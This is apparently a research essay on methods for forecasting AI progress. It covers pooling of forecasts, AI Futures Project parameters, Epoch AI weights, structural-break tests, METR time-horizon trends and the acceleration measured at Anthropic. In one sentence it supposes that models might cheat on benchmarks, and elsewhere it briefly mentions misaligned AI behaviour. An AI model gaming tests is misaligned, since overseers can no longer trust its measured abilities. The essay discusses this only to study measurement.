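| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |

The required uplift affects the forecast least, even though it seems like the hardest number to guess. Raising it to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months.

The present uplift matters much more, and estimates of it vary widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, although METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The average in an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 was 4x.

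The estimated doubling time also depends on Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. Eli Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was unusually far ahead of the company's trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

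If employees reported twice the true gain in both surveys, the estimated doubling time would still be right, and only the starting point would be off, by one doubling too high. But the surveys differed in ways that may explain some of the apparent growth. Lifland and colleagues report in a footnote that the 1.25x was a median from a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean.

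### One framework, three forecasts

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead each chose their own parameters, ran the model with all three methods, and combined the results using their own weights. After final adjustments, they published these dates for the automated coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
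| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They gave uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo gave it about 50%, according to figures from the model's website that a reader quoted in the comments. In the same figures, Kokotajlo's uplift method alone has a median of October 2027, only a month earlier than the final forecast. That median is earlier than the simple calculation's May 2028, at least partly because the full model lets uplift grow faster as AI nears full automation.

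The weights probably explain little of the 26-month gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, because the three methods gave similar dates. Most of the gap must come from the parameters and the final adjustments. A linear pool also limits how much any one method can change the combined forecast. If the time-horizon method had a weight of 25%, changing METR's troublesome parameter could move the combined probability for any date by at most 25 percentage points.

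Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods agreed, and this made him slightly more confident. How much their agreement should raise confidence depends on how correlated their errors are. Suppose each method is typically wrong by 12 months. The average of the three would typically be wrong by about 7 months if their errors were independent, but by about 11 if each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.8. The correlation is likely high because all three methods use the same model of effective compute and one person's guesses.

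Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose the parameters before seeing the results, although Lifland had already seen those of the simple uplift model. The methods had agreed, but less than three months later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speed-up they now estimated.

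When a reader remarked that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for AI that outperforms top experts had not converged, the two forecasters replied that this worried them. Another reader preferred a variety of views without pressure to conform. That seems right as long as nobody knows whose parameters are best, because three separate forecasts give more information than one agreed forecast would. Anyone who wants a single figure can still combine them. For January 2030, Lifland gives 50%, Halstead 60% and Kokotajlo nearly 90%, a simple average of about two thirds.

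Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster would have to correct for this assumption before combining Lifland's 50% chance of an automated coder before 2030 with a survey. If the forecaster sees a 20% chance of a deliberate slowdown that would rule this out, the 50% becomes 40%.

### Adjusting the model's answer

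The final adjustments produce what the AI Futures Project calls "all-things-considered" forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes one from December 2025, when Lifland moved the median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. Lifland made the change mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because it left out possible shortages of training data.

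An adjustment improves a forecast only if the outcome is closer to the adjusted forecast than to the original. Lifland's adjustment will have helped if the automated coder arrives after about September 2031, the midpoint between his original and adjusted dates.

Judging an adjustment before the event happens is risky. Lifland had also moved an earlier model's forecast for a slightly more capable "superhuman coder" from December 2028 to 2030. In December 2025, Lifland thought the later date looked better. By November 2026, all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, which made the original date look better again.

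Some adjustments imply a weight that the forecaster never states. In August 2026, Kokotajlo also considered how closely events were following AI 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, five or six months before the model's date. Kokotajlo moved the forecast one month earlier, which implies a weight of 17–20% on the scenario.

Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. A linear pool would give about the same result if Halstead put 11–14% of the weight on a world in which no automated coder arrives before 2035. Stating the adjustment that way would let readers judge whether such a world is that likely.

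Business forecasters have far more experience adjusting the output of statistical models. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examines more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies where staff could make such changes. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales.

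Large adjustments probably did better because staff had specific news, such as a coming promotion, that the software lacked. Small ones may often have been reactions to noise. By this standard, a possible data shortage is a fairly good reason to adjust an AI forecast, because it is a specific factor that the model omits. Unknown mistakes in the model are a weaker reason to move the median, since they could make its date too early or too late. They justify a wider range of dates unless such models usually err in one direction.

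Changes as small as Kokotajlo's one-month adjustment seldom help in business forecasting, but they are also too small to do much harm. The optimism finding is harder to apply because an AI forecaster could be biased towards early or late dates, and we could tell which only from a record of scored adjustments.

### Epoch AI's side-by-side pools

In Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts, eight staff members gave weights to five models and, separately, to five judgment-based forecasts. The table shows the average weights and the main results.

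| Forecast | Weight within its pool | Chance by 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Biological anchors | 50% | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 28% | 11% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 16% | 8% | after 2100 |
| Insights-based model | 3% | 8% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 3% | 25% | 2064 |
| *All models* | | *27%* | *2089* |
| **Judgments** | | | |
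| Samotsvety | 40% | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 23% | 63% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 17% | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 12% | 44% | 2060 |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | 8% | 40% | 2059 |
| *All judgments* | | *57%* | *2045* |

Several of the models do not extrapolate AI trends. The semi-informative priors model, for example, treats each past year of research as a failed attempt to build transformative AI and estimates the chance that the next one will succeed. The phase transitions model is based on how often the world economy has moved to a much faster mode of growth.

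Epoch AI combined the models in a linear pool, weighting each model by the probability that its assumptions are right. It combined the judgments, which are already meant to take everything into account, in a logarithmic pool, using a weighted geometric mean of the odds.

The weights matter much more for the models than for the judgment pool. One staff member gave biological anchors 83% and another gave it 14%. With the published probabilities, the first person's full set of weights gives a 41% chance by 2050, and the second person's gives 16%. No set of weights could move the judgment pool outside 40–63%, because all five of its forecasts lie in that range.

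Epoch AI warns that the choice of pooling method matters even more than the weights. How much it matters depends on the alternative method. Using the published probabilities, a geometric mean of odds would have lowered the models' combined chance by 2050 only from 29% to 24%. Averaging the median dates would have been much worse, because even with only 3% of the weight, the insights-based model would make the average at least 27 years later if its median were after 3000 than if it were 2100.

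Epoch AI did not weight the pool of models against the pool of judgments. Equal weights would give a 42% chance by 2050, and each ten percentage points of weight moved from models to judgments would add three points. Within the pools, staff weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions were to be roughly right, and each judgment by how likely they thought the forecaster was to be well calibrated, so a 40% weight on Samotsvety is not directly comparable with a 50% weight on biological anchors.

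Epoch AI describes the models as roughly supplying a starting estimate, which the judgments then update, so pooling the two could count the models twice. For example, if models and judgments each had half the weight, biological anchors would have 25% of the total and Cotra's personal forecast, derived from the same model, another 8.5%. Staff who favoured the model also tended to favour the personal forecast.

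### Transparency, double counting and scoring

| Procedure | What readers can check | Main risk of double counting | What events can score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment as model input | Every input and its effect | Experts extend trends already in the model | Each input, often within a few years |
| Weighted methods | Parameters, and weights if published | Methods share assumptions | Uplift, revenue and time horizons each year |
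| Adjustment by hand | The forecast before and after, if published | The trend already reflects the reason for adjusting | Whether the adjustment helped |
| Side-by-side pools | Each source's forecast and weight | Judgments draw on the same models | Very little until transformative AI arrives |

A forecast can be hard to understand even when every number is published. METR's simpler model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR acknowledges that a complex model can be more accurate, but it can also overfit and is harder to follow. Epoch AI's pools are the easiest of the four to recalculate by hand, although the reasons for each person's weights are mostly private.

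Double counting is easiest to miss when a forecaster adjusts a trend by hand, because the reason for the adjustment may sound new. Halstead considered that poor reasoning or misaligned behaviour by AI might delay the automated coder, then noted that the uplift trend should already reflect these problems. They would justify a later date only if they got worse. Likewise, Kokotajlo's team expects increasingly powerful models every few months, so an impressive release should bring the date forward only if it is better than the trend implied.

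The weights given to each model are the hardest part of a combined forecast to score. If 2030 passes without transformative AI, the weight on biological anchors should fall only from 50% to 49%, because Epoch AI's five models all gave that outcome a probability between 92% and 99%. If transformative AI arrived by then, the weight should rise to 63%, but the forecast would no longer be needed.

Forecasts of inputs can be scored much sooner. The superforecasters predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, which was already below Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. That gave reason to doubt their spending forecasts without waiting until 2070. Adjustments made by hand are also simple to score if the forecaster publishes the forecast with and without them, since both versions predict the same event. Forecasters who did this for yearly figures, such as coding uplift or revenue,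 could learn within a few years whether their adjustments usually help.

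## What counts as a regime shift in AI progress

AI forecasters who extrapolate training compute, revenue or time horizons assume that the process behind past growth will continue. A regime shift is a lasting change in that process, after which relations fitted to older data are misleading. In 2020, election forecasters could see immediately that the pandemic had pushed the economy outside the range of past data. AI forecasters usually have less evidence, such as two or three new models that score above the trend line, and those scores can have several quite different causes.

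### Five explanations for a score above the trend

Suppose a capability index has been rising 12 points a year, and the latest model scores 6 points above the trend line. The simplest explanation is noise, or random variation in which models companies release and which tasks happen to suit them. In that case, later models will fall back to the line. If the cause is a level shift, a one-time jump after which the trend continues at its old rate, later models will stay 6 points above the line. A slope change, a lasting change in the rate of growth, matters much more. If the pace doubled six months ago, the gap would also be 6 points now, but it would grow to 30 points in two years.

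The measurement may also have changed. If testers replaced some tasks with ones that suit newer models, or if the models started to cheat, scores would rise faster than ability.

A change in what drives the trend is the hardest kind of regime shift to see because it can leave the trend line straight. For example, progress that used to come from larger training runs might now come from AI systems' help with research, at the same overall speed. A forecaster who still expected progress to slow when companies ran short of chips would be using a relation that no longer held.

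Slope changes and changes of driver are regime shifts. After a level shift, the forecaster can move the line up and keep its slope, although a large jump may be the first sign of another kind of change. Noise and instrument changes aren't changes in AI progress. Several of these have probably happened at once in AI.

Whether a trend bends also depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals, from one hour to two, four and eight, curves upward when plotted in hours but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, where one more unit always means the same amount. A claim that progress has doubled in speed therefore applies only to the index used to measure it.

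### How break tests work

The economist Gregory Chow published the classic test in 1960. The forecaster picks a date, fits one straight line to the whole series, and then fits separate lines to the data before and after that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with the noise that remains:

F = ((R − R₁ − R₂) ÷ 2) ÷ ((R₁ + R₂) ÷ (n − 4))

R is the sum of squared errors around the single line, R₁ and R₂ are the sums around the separate lines, and n is the number of observations. The two separate lines have four coefficients in total, two more than the single line. If noise alone would produce an F this large less than 5% of the time, the forecaster concludes that the line changed.

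The 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who tests twenty dates and keeps the most convincing one would have a 64% chance of a false alarm if the tests were independent. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. Their procedure tries every permitted placement of the breaks and keeps the one with the smallest total squared error. It adds another break only if this improves the fit by more than a search through pure noise usually would. Each segment needs a minimum length, often 15% of the data. With 40 monthly observations, that minimum is six months, so the procedure can't place a break in the last few months.

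In Bayesian changepoint detection, the forecaster starts with a small probability that the trend breaks in any given month. For each possible break date, and for no break, the forecaster multiplies the starting probability by how likely the observed data would be in that case, then rescales the results to add up to one. The forecaster can update these probabilities with each new AI model. The method requires no minimum wait, but two or three observations seldom outweigh a low starting probability.

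### Why confirmation comes late

After a slope change, the gap between the new trend and the old one starts at zero. For the first few months it is smaller than the noise, so no statistical method can reliably detect the change that early.

Suppose an index stands at 100 and has been rising one point a month, and individual models typically score 2 points above or below the trend. After month 0, the pace doubles. Beforehand, a forecaster gives this doubling a 5% chance and no change a 95% chance. The last column compares the best-fitting slope change with the best-fitting jump, and a figure above 1 means the slope change fits better.

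| Month | Old trend | New model's score | Probability that the pace doubled | Slope change against jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 104 | 9% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 102 | 102 | 6% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 103 | 107 | 28% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 104 | 105 | 13% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 105 | 112 | 98% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 106 | 112 | over 99% | 7 |
| 7 | 107 | 117 | over 99% | about 300 |

The forecaster's probability that something has changed is still 13% after four months and reaches 98% a month later. But at that point a slope change fits only 2.7 times as well as a one-time jump. A year later, the jump would leave the index 3 points above the old trend, while the slope change would put it about 17 points above. The forecaster therefore knows that something has changed before knowing what to extrapolate. Real forecasters have to wait longer, because this one knew the date and size of the possible change in advance.

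Ho and colleagues tested a method of this kind on simulated benchmark data. They fitted a line with one bend to the scores of frontier models and counted the change as an acceleration if the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. With moderate noise, they detected a true doubling within two to three months. Increasing the noise from half its baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time.

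Their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method never misses a real doubling. A reported acceleration should then raise that probability only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating such reports as a reason to investigate, which seems right.

### The acceleration of 2024

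On real data, the same method put the bend in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before then, on the scale they used at the time, and by 0.689 afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of their threshold of two.

The date is a little early to match the arrival of reasoning models, because OpenAI didn't release its first, o1-preview, until September. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted later data. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. A single bent line can't include a jump, so it may have to turn upwards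 early to reach the later scores.

By this account, 2024 brought a level shift, a slope change and a change of driver within a few months. Epoch AI notes that, at about the same time, companies began using more computing power when models answer questions, doing more reinforcement learning in training, and using models that write out their reasoning. The data can't separate these causes. They also can't determine the new growth rate very precisely, because several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines.

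The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have recently trained them for. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show a real break. The three measures that did show acceleration cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and progress elsewhere may have changed less.

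#### How much the new tasks explain

Growth in METR's time horizons appears to have sped up, from a doubling every seven months to one about every four since early 2024. Some of this speed-up could come from METR revising its tasks in January 2026. METR published estimates for both the old and revised sets of tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
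| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The old tasks already showed most of the acceleration. The rate rose from 1.9 doublings per year over the whole period to 3.4 since 2024 on the old tasks, and to 4.1 on the revised ones, so the revision accounts for about a third of the total increase. It steepened the line by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the comparison isn't between identical sets of models.

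A subtler measurement effect could also have contributed to the acceleration. Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so horizons should grow unusually fast while models pass through that range. On the revised tasks, GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes in February 2025, so much of the acceleration happened in the range where the scale exaggerates progress.

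Growth did not slow once horizons passed 30 minutes, as it should have if that explanation were complete. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, a gain of 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. Two models are a small sample, but they support a real change in slope.

Errors in the human times affect time horizons much more than doubling times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that few people or none had completed. It found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the slope of the trend. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

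Forecasters were slow to recognize how much progress had accelerated. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* estimated that recent progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. By January 2026, METR's figures for the old tasks implied that progress had been 80% faster since 2024.

### Anthropic after October 2025

The next possible break is harder to judge because most of the evidence is secret. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence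 had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and it is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

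METR's overall judgment, which also drew on the redacted evidence, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple close to 1.3 or 3. The low end of the range for AECI, 1.1, is barely an acceleration, so an outsider who sees only the public numbers has reason to be less sure than METR.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would still be 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Progress may therefore have sped up before AI became the main cause of the acceleration.

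#### A jump or a steeper slope

Anthropic's Mythos models, which are larger than its Opus models, arrived during this period and scored far above their predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models that METR included do not fit that explanation, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

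dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a combination also matched the data quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The choice matters more for longer forecasts. METR's trend line rises about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Over the next three years, the index would gain about 46 points if there had been only a jump, 75 on dprkay's reading and 87 on METR's.

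Mythos can't have sped up the research that produced it, and researchers need time to learn to use a new model and to train the next one. As dprkay points out, if AI assistance caused an acceleration at Mythos, that assistance must have come from an earlier model such as Opus 4.5. In the same post, dprkay also says the error bars are wide enough that the pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

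A recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining results poses a similar puzzle. After METR published an analysis of it, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argued that it could be a one-time catch-up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would look like an acceleration for several months and then end. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation. It is a good candidate because it requires no new driver of progress.

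#### When Anthropic could have known

The delay before confirmation had practical consequences here. Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and described a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

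METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months later and about a year after the change in slope. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a threshold at exactly 2 will tend to trigger late.

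### If compute slows down

A regime shift could also make progress slower. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the observation that time horizons and the compute used for research and training both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two parts. Effective training compute determines the time horizon, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. When both kinds of compute grow together, this gives

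growth of horizon = γ × (1 + a) × growth of compute

Both growth rates are logarithmic. γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute, and a is the percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more experimental compute. With the paper's values of 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for a, the horizon grows 0.89% for every 1% of growth in compute. If compute grows about 3.8x a year, the horizon doubles every seven months. If compute growth halves, the horizon doubles every fourteen months.

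They checked part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which larger versions used more compute but much the same algorithms. The relation between compute and time horizon was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some flattening at the top. They don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after the slowdown. If the doubling time rose from seven months to fourteen in 2028, a milestone still two doublings away would arrive 14 months late, and one six doublings away would arrive 42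 months late.

The 2033 date already looks too late. Faisal reports that recent models can finish about a week's work, which is only two doublings short of a working month. Models would reach that point in mid-2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and in early 2028 even if each takes twice as long. Milestones far beyond a month could still face long delays.

The main dispute is over the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues state that this assumption rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems doing research improve AI without much more hardware. In a version of their model where human researchers matter, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so the result hardly changed. But the number of human researchers grows slowly, and AI labour could grow much faster.

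METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence against a strict link between compute and progress, because progress appears to have sped up without faster growth in training compute. It doesn't show that progress would continue if compute growth slowed, since AI researchers also need hardware for their experiments. Companies' spending plans change well before their models do, so forecasters who track those plans as well as the capability trend could suspect this shift before it appears on a capability chart.

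### When the measurements fail

A slope change is hardest to detect when the best models are close to the limit of the test. Only five of the 228 tasks that METR used until November took people 16 hours or more. A model with an even chance of solving each of five independent tasks has a 38% chance of solving either at most one or at least four. METR's fitted curve also uses results from shorter tasks, but those provide little information about a model that nearly always succeeds on them.

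METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the human times for the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the problem. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, up from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. Those point estimates imply a doubling time of about two months. But the 95% interval that Cotra reports runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement was consistent with anything from no progress to more than a year's progress at the recent rate.

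In November, Kinniment and colleagues presented METR's longer and more open-ended tasks, acknowledging in the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks solve the saturation problem but bring back the problem from January, because a change in slope could now come from the tasks rather than the models. METR can separate the two causes by running older models on the new tasks, as it did in January, although companies withdraw some old models.

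The new tasks also cover abilities that the old ones missed. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which fits a general pattern of weaker results where success is hard to check automatically. Reinforcement learning, the driver of the recent acceleration, works best where a computer can check the answer, so it may not help equally with all kinds of work.

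#### Naam's objection

Naam argues that the exponential charts are wrong about real work. In addition to the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps mentioned earlier for OpenAI and Google, the original AI 2027 scenario is off by a factor of more than 110 for both companies. Naam attributes the charts' error to the need for tasks that can be scored clearly and automatically, which excludes much of the messy work of real research.

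If the factor were constant, it would be a measurement error that left the trend intact. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, performance on real work would be about 20 months behind the benchmarks but improving at the same rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did, which would mean that the acceleration is at least partly confined to benchmarks.

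Four months is very little time to measure a growth rate, as the simulated series showed. The internal measure may also change as models improve. If staff respond to a better model by giving it vaguer, harder work, success rates at a given task length will rise more slowly than the model's ability.

Naam responds to three objections from critics. The first concerns impossible tasks, which would explain the gap's growth only if they were becoming more common. The second is that the ECI may not be the best basis for estimating time horizons. METR's direct measurements would avoid converting from the ECI, but they have their own problems at time horizons this long. The third is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. That wouldn't affect the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare estimates for the same models, but it could mean that the slow growth inside OpenAI is not typical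 of the frontier. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data.

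## How the weights should change after a regime shift

Weights based on past errors are useful only while trend extrapolation and expert judgment stay about as accurate as they were. After a regime shift, either may become less accurate, and forecasters need years of new results to find out by how much. Until then, they have to set the weights by argument.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of METR's longest 50% time horizon, published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, shows how much a forecast can depend on which doubling rate is extrapolated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, held the record at about 5 hours. The forecast's deadline was the end of 2026, 13.2 months after that release. By then, the record would reach about 18 hours if horizons doubled every seven months, the long-run rate, and about 49 hours if they doubled every four months, as they had since 2024.

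Cotra's median was 24 hours. Because horizons grow by multiplication, it makes sense to average their logarithms, and the weight on the fast trend is then

log(24 ÷ 18.5) ÷ log(49.3 ÷ 18.5) ≈ 27%

Cotra never chose this figure. Cotra got the initial 20 hours by rounding a seven-month doubling time to two doublings a year and counting from January. Strict extrapolation from January gives 16.4 hours for the slow trend and 43 for the fast one. With those values, the same 24 hours implies a weight of 40% on the fast trend.

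In the January post, Cotra also predicted that the top ECI score, which was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, would reach 169. Stating the weights would have shown that the recent pace got nearly all the weight in this forecast and about a quarter in the other. It is hard to see why the weights should differ, since both measures had sped up at about the same time.

### More judgment, more trend or equal weights

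One response to a regime shift is to give judgment more weight, because most of the trend's data come from the old process. If growth doubled six months ago, a straight line fitted to two years of monthly data will pick up only 18% of the change. Experts can react at once, and some of them know the cause. METR's staff learned things inside Anthropic that aren't in any public chart. Kokotajlo and colleagues give some weight to company researchers who keep predicting that AI will soon automate AI research. They point out that we would have good reason to doubt an automated coder will arrive by 2029 if nobody at the companies expected one by then. But this argument supports giving more weight only to people who know something about the cause, and most survey respondents know little more than the chart shows.

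The opposite response is to give the trend more weight, because experts stay anchored to the old pace. Todd often chose figures halfway between the old and new trends, and most were too low. The AI Futures Project assumed until April 2026 that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, then Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland changed his to 4.5. The earlier assumption is close to the 165 days METR measured on its old tasks for models since 2023, and the later ones are close to the 131 days it measured for the same period on its revised tasks. Growth since 2024 had been faster on both sets of tasks, so the forecasters were following the trend, but over a window that included a slower period.

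Forecasters who seem anchored were sometimes only being cautious and turned out to be wrong. Greenblatt thought a jump in 2025 was plausible, and the people who ignored that argument did better. The case for relying on the trend also assumes that someone has refitted it, since more weight on the seven-month trend would have made Cotra's forecast worse.

A forecaster who finds neither argument convincing can move towards equal weights, since errors from the old regime no longer show which source is better. Another reason, given in *Pooling of Forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, 2004), is that a plain average can beat the best model when every model is wrong in some way and a break affects them differently. Equal weights on the two trends would have given Cotra 30 hours.

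Equal weights limit the damage from trusting the wrong source, but they can add a large error if one source is clearly wrong. They also offer no protection if the experts have copied the old trend, because both sources then project the old pace. The trend needs to be refitted before it is weighted, and equal weights are then reasonable if the experts have separate evidence.

### How much old data to keep

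Pesaran and Timmermann (2007) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that fitting a trend only to data from after a break is often a mistake. Older data bias the estimate but also reduce its noise, so a forecaster should keep some of them when the reduction in noise matters more than the bias.

Suppose an index rose one point a month until six months ago and has risen two points a month since. Each monthly observation is typically 2 points off the trend line. The table shows how well a fitted straight line recovers the new rate of two points a month.

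| Months of data | Average fitted rate | Typical error from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 1.56 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 1.82 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Using only the six months after the break is no better than using twelve. The best window here is nine months, three of them from before the break. A real forecaster doesn't know the date of the break and so couldn't pick nine months with confidence, but the example is a good reason to keep some of the old data.

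Short data windows have recently worked well for forecasting time horizons. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* gave doubling times of 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and about 210 days historically. Extrapolating at those rates from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes gives 4.0, 3.4 and 3.3 hours for late November. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 4 hours and 49 minutes on the same tasks, so the shortest window came closest but was still too low. In March 2026, Cotra similarly concluded that using only the previous year to forecast the next would probably have worked better. Both tests come from a period of acceleration, though, and short windows will do badly in the year after a period of rapid growth ends.

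Forecasters can discount the sources' old errors in the same way. Diebold and Pauly (1987), in *Structural Change and the Combination of Forecasts*, proposed weights that give recent errors more influence than older ones. Suppose the trend missed by 2 points in each of four years and by 6 in the latest, while experts missed by 4 every year. If the errors are uncorrelated and all five years count equally, the trend should get 61% of the weight. If each year counts half as much as the one after it, the trend's weight falls to 44%.

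After discounting, those five cases carry only about as much information as 2.8 equally weighted ones. If the forecaster also pulls the result towards equal weights, using the 15 notional cases from the earlier example, the trend gets 49% of the weight. With records as short as those in AI, careful discounting therefore produces a forecast very close to a plain average.

### Restarting from the latest measurement

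In February 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, and it later corrected the estimate to about 12 hours. For a model released then, the slow trend predicted 6.3 hours and the fast trend predicted 7.6. The fast trend was closer, but the measurement's 95% interval corresponds to a typical error of about one doubling.

The 12-hour reading is 0.92 doublings above the slow trend and 0.66 above the fast one. With normally distributed errors, the reading favours the fast trend by a factor of

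e^((0.92² − 0.66²) ÷ 2) ≈ 1.23

If Cotra's implied 27% is the probability that the fast trend is right, this raises that probability to about 31% and the December forecast from 24 hours to 25.

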